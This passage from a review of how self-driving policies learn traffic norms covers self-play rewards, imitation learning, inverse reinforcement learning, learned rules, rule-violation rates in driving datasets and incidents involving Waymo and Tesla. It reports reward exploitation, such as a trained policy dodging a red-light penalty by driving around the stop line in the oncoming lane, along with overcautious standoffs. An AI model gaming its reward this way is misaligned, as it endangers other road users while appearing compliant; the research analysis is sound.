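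This reward would probably also do badly on Knox and colleagues' test of crash risk. Even at the safest setting, a collision at 36 km/h loses the car only 4 points, as many as it gains from four goals. The trained cars still hardly ever crash, because a car that drives well in this simulation can avoid collisions without giving up many goals. A low penalty is a problem mainly where the car has to trade safety for progress.

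Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also measured how human the driving was, with a score that rates how likely the real drivers' movements are under the simulated ones. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 overall. The practical range is narrow, since recorded human driving scored 0.72 and a policy that left every vehicle standing still scored 0.50. GIGAFLOW came fairly close to the human recordings on acceleration (0.25 against 0.33) but was much further away on speed (0.26 against 0.56). The speed score doesn't show whether the cars were too fast or too slow, but in the Waymax scenarios the policy covered 7 percent more distance than the human drivers had. That difference is small, but it fits a reward that favours arriving sooner.

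### An attempt to repeat it

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on at most 630 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. They scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. The difference in scale may explain part of the gap, but several of the failures also follow from what the reward included and left out.

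The policy's training objective had no term for giving way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenarios in which two vehicles would meet at a junction or roundabout, one of them coming from a side road with a yield line. The vehicles never collided, but in 59 percent of cases the one on the main road gave way. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The policy had learned a way of sharing junctions that worked between its own vehicles but was unrelated to the law, and a human driver on the main road would not expect to have to brake.

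The reward penalised crossing a red light, but the simulated stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car drove around the line in the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because CARLA's definition of a violation differs from the one used in training. GIGAFLOW had few such violations despite an apparently very similar red-light penalty, and Sisask and colleagues do not explain why.

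They propose closing this loophole by also penalising driving through a junction while the light is red. Giving way is harder to fix because they have not found a general method for deciding whether a vehicle has yielded at a line. For behaviour like this, they suggest combining self-play with human data.

### Too much caution

A rule-only agent can also be too timid. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for only one. The car that goes first earns 10 points, and a car that waits and then follows earns 9. A car that collides loses 100 points, and if both wait, neither earns anything. If the other car goes with probability q, going earns 10(1 − q) − 100q on average and waiting earns 9q, so going is better only when q is below about 8 percent. If each policy estimates q at 10 percent, both cars wait, and they keep waiting unless something changes their estimates. People resolve this by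 waving, flashing their lights or edging forward.

More realistic collision penalties make the problem worse. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. If ten-kilometre trips earn 10 points each, holding an agent to that standard requires a crash penalty of about 829,000 points. With that penalty, the car at the gap should go only if the chance of the other car moving is below about 1 in 83,000. Knox and colleagues note that a heavy penalty can also stall training early on, because staying parked is the best choice for an agent that can't drive yet. They suggest starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

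In the Tartu project's CARLA tests, the car got stuck in 17 percent of scenarios. Some of these were standoffs that began when the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The car and the oncoming vehicle braked in time but then stayed where they were.

A planner's design can also make it cautious, even without any learning. PDM, which won a planning competition in 2023, follows its lane and picks the best of 15 speed plans. It cannot change lanes, and Distelzweig and colleagues call it overly conservative. In simple rule-based traffic, it scored 64 out of 100 on randomly chosen scenarios but only 24 on crowded ones.

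### Waymo's cars in traffic

Cars on public roads have had similar difficulties. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed several of the taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some were blocking one another. It suggested that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because certain cars may have to move first.

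Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but with so many lights out at once, the requests piled up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion in some places. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". The account attributes the delays to the backlog of requests and doesn't discuss how Waymo trains its driving policy, so it shows that caution can add to congestion but not what rule-only training produces.

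Waymo was already trying to make its cars less passive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product director Chris Ludwick said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The article also describes a pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it.

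Other incidents involved instructions from the police. On 6 November 2026, officers were holding back traffic on a California freeway while debris was cleared. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and returned to the queue after officers closed the gap. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that California banned the company's cars from freeways that month, citing a series of incidents, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company also issued a recall, which it is handling with a software update, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone is directing traffic by hand. An officer's signal can override the posted rules, so a car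 that follows only those rules would get such situations wrong, but these reports don't establish that this is why the car tried to pass.

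## How are driving norms learned from human trajectories?

Recorded drives contain much of what rule-only agents lack, such as how hard people usually accelerate and how they slow down for a junction. Turning these trajectories into a norm requires a model, which can copy the drivers' actions, infer a reward that explains them, predict a range of acceptable actions, or produce an explicit rule.

Suppose a camera at a junction in a 50 km/h zone measures the speeds of 100 cars, each 20 metres before the line. The way is clear for 60 of them. For the other 40, a vehicle with priority is coming from the north.

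| Speed (km/h) | Cars, way clear | Cars, vehicle coming |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 24 |
| 25 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 | 12 | 0 |
| 45 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 55 | 3 | 0 |

### Copying the action

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats driving as a prediction problem. The policy π gives every possible action a a probability in the situation s, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of what the drivers did:

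L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

The sum covers every recorded pair of situation and action. When the way is clear, a policy that gives each of the four speeds a 25 percent probability has an average loss of 1.39 per car. A policy that copies the proportions in the table has the lowest possible loss, 1.16: 20 percent for 40 km/h, 50 percent for 45, 25 percent for 50 and 5 percent for 55. A policy that gave 55 km/h zero probability would have an infinite loss, because three drivers drove at that speed. The clone therefore learns to speed occasionally, although a car that always took the most likely action would drive at 45 km/h.

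Predicting probabilities also avoids a problem with averages. If a network had to output one speed and couldn't see the crossing vehicle, its best guess would be the average of all 100 cars, 35 km/h, a speed nobody drove. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained clones with two outputs for a pedestrian-crossing game. One output gives the probabilities of accelerating, braking and holding speed, and the other gives a change of speed for each action.

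An engineer can give a behavior-cloned policy any situation and read off the probabilities it assigns to different actions. But the network contains no readable account of why drivers slow down or which speeds they would consider wrong.

### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that the drivers seem to be maximising. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, points out that infinitely many rewards make any given behaviour optimal. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all driving is equally good. The maximum-entropy version avoids this answer by assuming that drivers choose better trajectories more often, but not always:

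P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory τ. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one (*SocialTraj*, 2025). Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded trajectories as likely as possible.

At the junction, each speed can represent a trajectory. When the way was clear, 45 km/h was 2.5 times as common as 40, so its reward must be ln 2.5, or about 0.92, higher. The reward for 50 is 0.69 below that for 45, and the reward for 55 is 2.30 below it. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the data, because it would make all four speeds equally common.

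*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) builds the reward from a weighted sum of features, including speed, comfort, traffic rules and safety. An engineer can see from the weights how much comfort drivers gave up for speed. Among the models that reproduce the drivers' average features, the maximum-entropy model makes the fewest further assumptions. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) applies this idea to junctions with traffic lights, while *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets the reward differ between drivers.

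Many rewards still fit the same recordings. Adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, because it cancels out in the division. A more serious ambiguity arises when two possible reasons for slowing down always occur together. Suppose the junction has a speed bump and a hedge that hides the road to the north. Drivers may slow to 45 because of the bump, the hedge or both, and we cannot tell which from the recordings. A reward that penalises only fast driving over bumps fits the data perfectly, but at the next junction, with a hedge and no bump, the car would drive past the hedge at full speed.

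Mixed driving styles make the choice of reward harder. Koev created simulated drivers with egoistic, prosocial and altruistic attitudes, and pooled equal shares of their trajectories at a junction. A policy trained on the mixture ran out of time in 58 percent of trials. Koev then added a penalty for departing from a balance, set by the designer, between the car's own progress and its effect on its neighbours. With the egoistic setting, the car arrived in 55 percent of trials and crashed in 29 percent. With the prosocial setting, it arrived in 46 percent and crashed in 23 percent, and with the altruistic setting it crashed in 11 percent. The recordings were the same each time, so the designer's preference made the difference. (None of these cars drove well, but the egoistic and prosocial drivers they learned from crashed in 29 and 25 percent of trials themselves.)

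### Predicting a range

For the hybrid method at the SUMO junction, Varys and colleagues learned only which speeds are acceptable. They used regression, which fits a function that outputs numbers, to train a neural network on simulated drivers with various top speeds and accelerations. The network predicts the lowest and highest acceptable speeds for each situation. At the junction with the camera, the ranges would be 40 to 55 km/h when the way is clear and 15 to 25 km/h when a vehicle is coming.

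Every speed in the range counts the same, so 55 is as acceptable as 45, even though only one driver in twenty chose 55. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish social from antisocial driving if both are legal and occur in the data, and they suggest accounting for how often each behavior occurs. Leaving out the fastest 5 percent would lower the upper limit to 50 here. But someone has to choose that cutoff, and elsewhere it could remove rare but sensible behavior, such as braking hard for a child.

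The network's two output numbers are easy to compare with a speed limit, but the network itself is much harder to check because it gives a different pair for every situation. Varys and colleagues do not consider it explainable.

### Growing a rule from a tree

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents a method that produces rules people can read. For each feature, such as speed, the method estimates how densely the recordings cover its values and cuts the feature into intervals around the peaks in density. It keeps the feature that gives the cleanest cut, then repeats within each interval. The resulting boxes contain the recorded driving, and everything outside them counts as a violation.

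Speeds at the junction peak near 20 and 45 km/h. A tree could therefore produce a slow box for when a vehicle is coming and a fast box for when the way is clear. The corresponding formula would forbid driving above 55 km/h at any time, or above 25 km/h when a vehicle is coming. An engineer could immediately see that the 55 km/h bound conflicts with the posted limit and change the bound.

Baert and colleagues argue that a policy is safe if its average behaviour lies in the learned region. This argument requires the region to be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. They state that joining boxes preserves convexity, but this is not true in general. For example, a car doing 32 km/h lies between the slow box and the fast box but in neither. The rules don't depend on this argument, because the learner is penalised at each step where it breaks one.

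From the highD motorway recordings, the method learned that a car should drive between 74 and 171 km/h and keep at least 18.8 metres from the vehicles ahead and behind. That distance doesn't depend on speed, whereas the braking formula for the following distance required 30 metres at 108 km/h. Another learned rule pushes cars out of the right-hand lane in some conditions. Baert and colleagues call this rule debatable, and it conflicts with the German duty to keep right. Even so, agents trained with the learned rules collided and left the road less often than agents trained without constraints or with hand-designed penalties.

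### What correct driving leaves out

Examples of correct driving show some of what is allowed, but not its limits. No driver in the table was doing 30 or 60 km/h with the way clear. People know that 60 is illegal there and 30 is merely slow, but nothing in the recordings distinguishes the two. A rule that allows any speed from 0 to 200 km/h fits all 100 cars, and so does one that allows only the seven speeds in the table.

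Baert and colleagues use the task reward to help decide which learned rules to keep. They count how often the new agent breaks each rule during training, then delete the rules it rarely broke. If an agent rewarded for arriving early keeps trying to exceed 55 and human drivers never did, the drivers probably had a reason to hold back. The same agent would seldom drive below 40 on a clear road, so the method would delete the lower limit. This reasoning works only if the agent's reward roughly matches what the drivers wanted.

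The boundary also depends on the task people were recorded doing. In robot simulations, Baert and colleagues learned constraints from a robot pushing a box and applied them to one that only had to reach a goal. The second robot's average reward was 0.5, compared with 13.9 under constraints from its own task. When they applied the goal-reaching constraints to the box-pushing robot, the constraints were too loose and the violation penalty roughly doubled, from 26 to 55.

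Written rules can supply the missing bad examples. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) rank demonstrations by robustness and give negative rewards to the moments that violate a hard rule. With a written limit of 50, the three drivers at 55 would become examples of what to avoid. Other researchers are still trying to learn without bad examples. For instance, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints for systems such as a quadcopter.

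### Learning rules from good examples

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learned temporal-logic rules from recorded drives in Singapore, Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. A planner proposes 15 trajectories, the rules score each one, and the car follows the best-scoring one.

People provide the predicates. In this study, 63 predicates describe conditions, such as whether the car is approaching a stop sign, and 20 describe the planned action, such as whether the acceleration is comfortable. Training sets their thresholds and selects how to combine them with "always", "eventually", "not", "and" and "or". During training, each of these choices is a mixture of options whose weights can change gradually, and the final rule uses the option with the largest weight. At the junction, the method could learn that the speed must always stay below about 25 km/h when a vehicle is coming.

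Training favours rules that give the recorded drives high scores. On its own, this produces trivial rules such as "the ride is comfortable or it is not", which any drive satisfies. Xiong and colleagues therefore make every threshold slightly stricter after each training step and shift the connections between rules from "or" towards "and". If a rule becomes so strict that good drivers fail it, training on the recordings loosens it again. A speed limit that started at 80 km/h would fall until it reached the recorded drivers' speeds, somewhere near 55 km/h. In a car-following test, every learned rule was trivial when either adjustment was removed, but none was when both were applied at the chosen strengths.

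Three of the rules appeared in almost every run:

- The car always stays in the drivable area.
- If the time to a possible collision is always safe, the ride is always comfortable.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it overtakes at some point.

The second rule is sensible, since it allows hard braking only in danger. The third describes what drivers do, but speed limits generally still apply when overtaking. Because the rule is readable, a lawyer could find and remove it, which would be much harder if the habit were spread through a neural network's weights.

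The method also learned comfort thresholds from the data, and they were close to those from a user study. Its limit for forward acceleration was 1.1 m/s², compared with 1.23 in the user study, and its limits for braking and for turning left and right were 3 to 8 percent below the study's. However, each threshold depends partly on how strongly the training tightens it, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how the thresholds change with that setting.

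They tested the rules in closed-loop simulations based on nuPlan, with scores from 0 to 1 that combine safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort:

| What scored the plans | Other cars replayed | Other cars reacting |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Rules written by experts | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The learned rules beat the neural network by a large margin but the expert rules by only a small one, and the study doesn't give the variation between runs for these scores. With reacting traffic, the learned rules did better than the expert rules in six of nine types of scenario but slightly worse near pedestrians and cyclists (0.87 against 0.89). The scorer also received the other cars' next four seconds of movement from the recordings, which no car on a road would have. The method can only combine the predicates it is given, so it can't discover a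 norm that its designers hadn't thought to describe.

### Norms from a crossing game

A game can safely provide examples of the failures that recordings of good driving lack. Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University recruited 96 adults to play one in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing point on straight paths. Players controlled only their speed, using the plus and minus keys, and each game lasted about six seconds. Each person played 72 games against other participants and 36 against a program, without knowing which opponents were human. The study produced 3,456 games between people.

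Both players started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second they spent accelerating or braking. The first to cross gained 50. A collision reset both scores to zero, then took 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. Participants earned between 75 and 150 yuan, depending on how their total score ranked.

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the players' combined score, put collisions in a separate category, and identified three principles that distinguished good games from bad ones.

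*Outcome predictability* means that both players can soon tell who will go first. A neural network estimates the probabilities of the three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision), and the measure is their entropy:

h = −Σ p log₂ p

Probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent give an entropy of 0.57 bits, while 40, 40 and 20 percent give 1.52. A game's cumulative entropy is the total over the whole game. In the best games it usually stayed below 5.27, equivalent to about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty.

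*Value alignment* here means that one player pushes ahead while the other holds back, a narrower meaning than is usual in the field. Each player gets an angle, from 0° for selfish to 90° for altruistic, and in good games the two angles add up to about 90°. A lower sum means that both players are pushing ahead, and a higher sum means that both are waiting. The calculation uses only the players' speeds, so it measures who is holding back but not their motives.

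*Advantage awareness* means that the player with the better position goes first. Yang and colleagues gave one player a head start or a higher initial speed in some games, and measured how often the vehicle crossed first in each condition. The player with the advantage usually went first. When neither had a starting advantage, the vehicle still tended to go first, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its smaller collision penalty.

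### Giving the norms to language models

They then put five language models into 6,924 recorded moments from the games. Each model controlled one player for two seconds while the other player followed the recording, and the outcome network estimated the chances of a collision and of crossing first. With a plain description of the game, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama took more collision risk than people did but didn't gain priority more often. Doubao gained priority but took more risk, and GPT was safer but too cautious. Asking the models to predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own made little difference, and telling them to fear collisions made them overcautious.

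A prompt with the three principles worked best. It reduced the collision risk of DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama to below the human level, and they still crossed first as often as people did. Doubao crossed first more often than people at no extra risk, and GPT was less timid than under the other prompts. However, this prompt also gave the models the current angles and cumulative entropy, and the entropy came from the same network that was later used to evaluate the results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information.

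The language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. Twenty-four new participants then each played 72 games against these networks, believing they were usually playing one another. The norm-informed agent and its partner together scored nearly four times as much as the plain version and its partner, and 43 percent more than the average pair of people in the first experiment. The agent's own score was 24 percent above the human average, so its partner's was about 62 percent above it. This would fit an agent that gives way more readily than people do.

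The norm-informed agent's combined score was only 12 percent higher than that of the agent told to avoid collisions. The collision-avoiding agent must therefore also have beaten the human score, by about 28 percent, so a simple instruction to be careful was enough to achieve roughly two thirds of the norm-informed agent's gain over humans.

Yang and colleagues also played the agents against one another and against clones of the human players. None of the clones matched the norm-informed agent. The clone trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider selection, probably because its training data contained no recoveries from bad starts. Advantage awareness was essential when an agent played a copy of itself, because two identical agents need some difference in position to decide which goes first.

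A reinforcement learner also did better with the principles in its reward. Its estimated collision risk settled at about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for a learner with only the task reward. But the norm-informed reward also doubled the weight on collision risk and added a term for the players' joint expected score, so the improvement can't be attributed to the principles alone.

### From points to roads

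With the scoring system, researchers can measure how well two people coordinated, which is rarely possible with recordings from a street. They can also change one player's advantage and observe the effect on both. The results are good evidence that people settle priority through small changes of speed, and that an agent can learn to do this with strangers in real time.

Yang and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about what road users expect of each other. The players couldn't swerve, wave or make eye contact, and they lost only points in a crash. The vehicle never exceeded 22 km/h, and no traffic law applied. The researchers defined good coordination by the score and didn't ask the players what they considered fair, so the study's principles may describe a successful strategy more than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

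The scoring also shaped the norm. Pedestrians lost more in a collision, so they had more reason to wait. This became advice in the prompt that vehicles may be assertive and pedestrians should yield, although the law generally requires vehicles to yield to pedestrians at marked crossings.

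## Why is human driving data not enough?

Cloning, reward inference and learned ranges all treat recorded driving as a guide to good driving. Researchers test this assumption by checking the recordings against formal versions of traffic rules and counting the violations. Small violations are common and large ones are rare, but the rates depend heavily on how researchers define each rule.

### How often do recorded drivers break the rules?

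*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measures how well vehicles in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset follow two rules, the posted speed limit and a three-second following distance. The dataset has 103,354 twenty-second recordings from six US cities. Each vehicle gets a score between 0 and 1 for each rule. The speed score is the limit divided by the actual speed, so a car doing 55 in a 50 zone gets 0.91. The distance score is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the distance the car covers in three seconds.

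The average score was 0.967 for speed and 0.867 for distance. Drivers kept to the speed limit more than 60 percent of the time, and just over half always kept the full three-second gap. Almost all the speed scores were above 0.75. Bogdoll and colleagues describe this as driving no more than 25 percent over the limit, but by their formula a score of 0.75 means driving 33 percent over.

The speed figures exclude vehicles travelling below 80 percent of the limit, to filter out parked cars and queues. Those vehicles all comply with the limit, so excluding them understates overall compliance. The choice of rule matters even more for following distance. At 50 km/h, the three-second rule requires a gap of 42 metres, while the braking formula requires only 14, assuming a one-second reaction time and equally good brakes on both vehicles. A driver who follows at 20 metres complies with the formula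 but scores 0.48 under the three-second rule.

Esterle and colleagues tested their formal versions of German traffic law on dense traffic from the INTERACTION dataset, recorded at one merging road in Germany and one in China. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 percent of the time in Germany and 4 percent in China. These rates are much higher than in an earlier study because they account for the driver's reaction time. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. As a share of total recording time, these lane-change violations would be close to zero, since a lane change counts only at the instant the car crosses the line.

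Measurement errors can also look like bad driving. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared four datasets, three recorded from cars and one, DeepUrban, from drones. These are the shares of road users past each threshold, using the training part of the datasets that have one:

| Dataset | Faster than 14 m/s | Speeding up or braking by over 6 m/s² | Under 2 s from a collision | Crossing a solid line |
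|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| nuPlan | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% | 0.88% |
| Argoverse 2 | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% | 0.78% |
| DeepUrban | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% |

The first column measures speeding poorly because it uses one threshold, about 50 km/h, for every road. It includes a car doing 60 in a 70 zone as a violation but excludes one doing 45 in a 30 zone.

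The second column is even less reliable. Few people brake at 6 m/s² in ordinary traffic, so it is hard to believe that more than one road user in nine did so in Argoverse 2 while none did in DeepUrban. Kurenkov and colleagues calculate speed from successive positions a tenth of a second apart, and acceleration from successive speeds. Without smoothing, a 3 cm error in a single position is enough to produce a false acceleration of 6 m/s². The Lyft data contain speeds of almost 100 m/s, or 360 km/h.

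### Copied violations

An agent trained only on human driving data learns these bad habits along with the good ones. A clone of the drivers at the 50 km/h junction would speed about as often as they did, and so would every other car with the same software. If the car always took the most likely action, it would stop speeding at that junction, but it would speed every time on a road where most people drive at 55 in a 50 zone.

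Researchers disagree about how far a driving policy should imitate people. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people accept slight rule-bending, that it keeps traffic flowing, and that a car that ignores this practice can disturb surrounding traffic. Kurenkov and colleagues point out that human error causes most crashes, so imitating people is not always desirable. Both arguments can be right about different habits, but cloning a policy from human driving data provides no way to separate the habits worth keeping from the rest.

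### The Tesla investigation

It is harder to establish whether cars on public roads have learned violations in this way. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, a Tesla driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times. The opening document (NHTSA, 2025) covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

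In six of the reports, a car ran a red light at a junction and crashed. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other reports describe cars entering oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines or driving straight on from a turn-only lane. The regulator particularly wants to know whether these manoeuvres are too unexpected for a supervising driver to prevent.

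The number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December, when NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information. The agency asked how the system detects signals and lane markings, what it does when its map and sensors disagree, and how it warns the driver. Neither document mentions training on human driving. The same report could come from a car that misread a red light or one that had learned from impatient drivers, so these incidents are not evidence that imitation was the cause.

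NHTSA later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer parts of the request, after the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. In March 2026 the news site Electrek reported that the investigation was still open. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation, into how the system performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, which is a more advanced stage. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether to grant a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones.

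### Compounding error

A policy can go wrong even if every driver in its data was excellent. Small mistakes can carry it into situations that no recorded driver was in. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it even further from the situations in its data.

The usual training method hides this problem. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo model that predicts the movements of a self-driving car and the road users around it one step at a time, much as a language model predicts words. During training, the model predicts each step from the recorded movements up to that point, a technique called teacher forcing, but when it drives, it has to continue from its own earlier choices.

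A simple worst case shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a policy gets one decision in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations. A 22-second junction crossing takes about 220 decisions, so if mistakes had no after-effects, the car would make 0.022 mistakes per crossing on average. If instead the car gets every decision wrong after its first mistake, the average is about 2.4, more than a hundred times as many. With ε for the chance of a first mistake at each step and T for the number of decisions, the two averages are:

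no after-effects: εT

worst case: about εT²/2, as long as εT is small

Doubling the length of a trip doubles the number of mistakes if they grow linearly with trip length, and quadruples it in the worst case, where they grow quadratically. Real policies usually do better than the worst case because human drivers also drift a little and correct themselves, and the recordings include those corrections.

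Imitation can also reward a policy for continuing what the car is already doing. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained networks to predict a car's path for the next three seconds directly from camera images. They left out the car's past movements because these predict its next movements so well that the networks might not learn to interpret the images. But they included the current speed and acceleration, which contain some of the same information.

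### One frame in a thousand

Most driving is uneventful. In the data that Naumann and colleagues used, the car kept to its lane 91.8 percent of the time, turned 5.2 percent and changed lanes 3 percent. Their largest training set, 8,192 hours, therefore contains about 246 hours of lane changes. About 5 percent of the data came from roads with snow or ice. If people change lanes as often on those roads as elsewhere, only about 12 hours of the training set show lane changes on snow or ice.

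Crashes are rare in ordinary driving. The Waymo study used 447,000 hours of driving, covering about 9 million kilometres. At the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, ordinary drivers would have had about 11 crashes over that distance.

Rare situations also contribute little to the imitation loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the driver's actions, averaged over all frames. Suppose that in one frame in a thousand, a vehicle with priority is close and the driver brakes for it, while in the rest the driver does something routine, such as holding speed. The table compares two policies by the probability they give to what the driver did.

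| Policy | Routine frames | Frames where the driver yields | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 99% | 0.105 |
| Careless | 91% | 1% | 0.099 |

The careless policy almost never yields, yet it has a lower loss than the careful one. A difference of one percentage point in the routine frames affects the loss more than twice as much as the entire difference in yielding. If the careless policy learned to yield as reliably as the careful one, its average loss would fall by less than 5 percent, which an engineer could easily mistake for a minor improvement.

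In principle, training could get both kinds of frame right, since the policy with the lowest possible loss matches the human drivers in every frame. The trade-off arises because networks, datasets and training time are limited.

### No signal of severity

More recordings would provide more examples of yielding, but they wouldn't show that yielding matters more than other things drivers do. Suppose drivers also pull away gently from a green light in one frame in a thousand. A policy that gives this a probability of 1 percent in those frames adds 0.0046 to its average loss, the same amount the careless policy adds by failing to yield. The loss depends only on how often and how badly the policy mispredicts the driver, regardless of whether anyone gets hurt.

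How strictly drivers follow a norm may not show how serious it is to break it. Bogdoll and colleagues found that drivers respect speed limits more than following distances, but they suggest this is because the authorities enforce speed limits closely and the penalties are higher. The difference may therefore reflect policing more than danger. If nobody breaks a norm, it may be vital, or drivers may never have had a reason to break it. Moments when two norms conflict, such as when a driver has to cross a solid line to avoid a child, are the most informative, but they are rare in the recordings.

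### Filtering and weighting

One way to keep a policy from copying violations is to remove them from the data. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend this for the noisier datasets, and their software flags undesirable driving using thresholds like those in the table of datasets. But a filter can also remove what the policy most needs to learn. A filter that flags braking harder than 6 m/s² would flag a driver who braked to avoid a child. Filtering could also remove scenes less than two seconds from a collision, which show how drivers recover. The clone that Yang and colleagues trained only on the best crossing games did worse, probably because it had seen so few recoveries. A strict filter for the three-second gap would also remove almost half of the drivers in the Waymo data.

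Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings of Waymo's safety drivers, the people who sit at the wheel of its test cars, and left out driving the cars did themselves. This probably gives cleaner examples, but the imitation loss still treats a failure to yield like any other misprediction.

Designers can change that by giving critical frames more weight. In the example, the careful policy gets the lower loss when each yielding frame counts for more than about 2.4 routine ones. Some evidence supports emphasising rare cases. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that adding rare scenarios to the training data was more effective than sampling scenarios at random.

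Giving critical frames too much weight can make the policy brake too often. Suppose a hedge hides a side road, and in a hundred frames that look identical to the policy, drivers brake in one and hold their speed in 99. If the braking frame has a weight of 100 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the policy learns to brake about half the time, which would alarm the driver behind. Somebody also has to decide which frames are critical and how much weight to give them. If they use a traffic rule to decide, the policy no longer relies on driving data alone.

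### Collecting far more data

Naumann and colleagues trained policies on datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, each twice the size of the last, and tested them on recordings and in a closed-loop simulator. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises the results as roughly log-linear gains in both kinds of test, so each doubling of the data improves performance by about the same amount. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours therefore helps about as much as going from 16 to 32, but takes 256 times as much extra driving.

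Baniodeh and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Their models' training loss fell as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing reduced it by about the same proportion. For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more computing for training on additional data. They think this is partly because a driving model needs more examples to learn less common kinds of driving.

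The Waymo model's closed-loop results also improved as its training loss fell, even though it learned only by predicting recorded movements. Earlier research had suggested that success in open-loop tests is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving. The Waymo results are good evidence that more data and computing can reduce the damage from compounding error without closed-loop training. The model's design may also have helped. It chooses each movement from a fixed set, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect hides small inaccuracies that would otherwise build up.

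However, a policy can improve on average and still keep failing in rare situations, as the careless policy shows. Baniodeh and colleagues also briefly studied a cheaper source of data, the other road users whom their cars record in passing. Their driving would give a policy many more examples, but most would come from ordinary drivers, so it could bring back the violations that using safety drivers was meant to avoid.

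*DriveVLA-W0* argues that a few numbers describing the driver's action are a sparse training signal for a large network. To get more out of each recording, it adds world modelling, in which the network also learns to predict how the scene will develop. Predicting a crossing vehicle's path is useful for yielding, but the network still has to learn that hitting the vehicle is worse than braking late.

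### Training in closed loop

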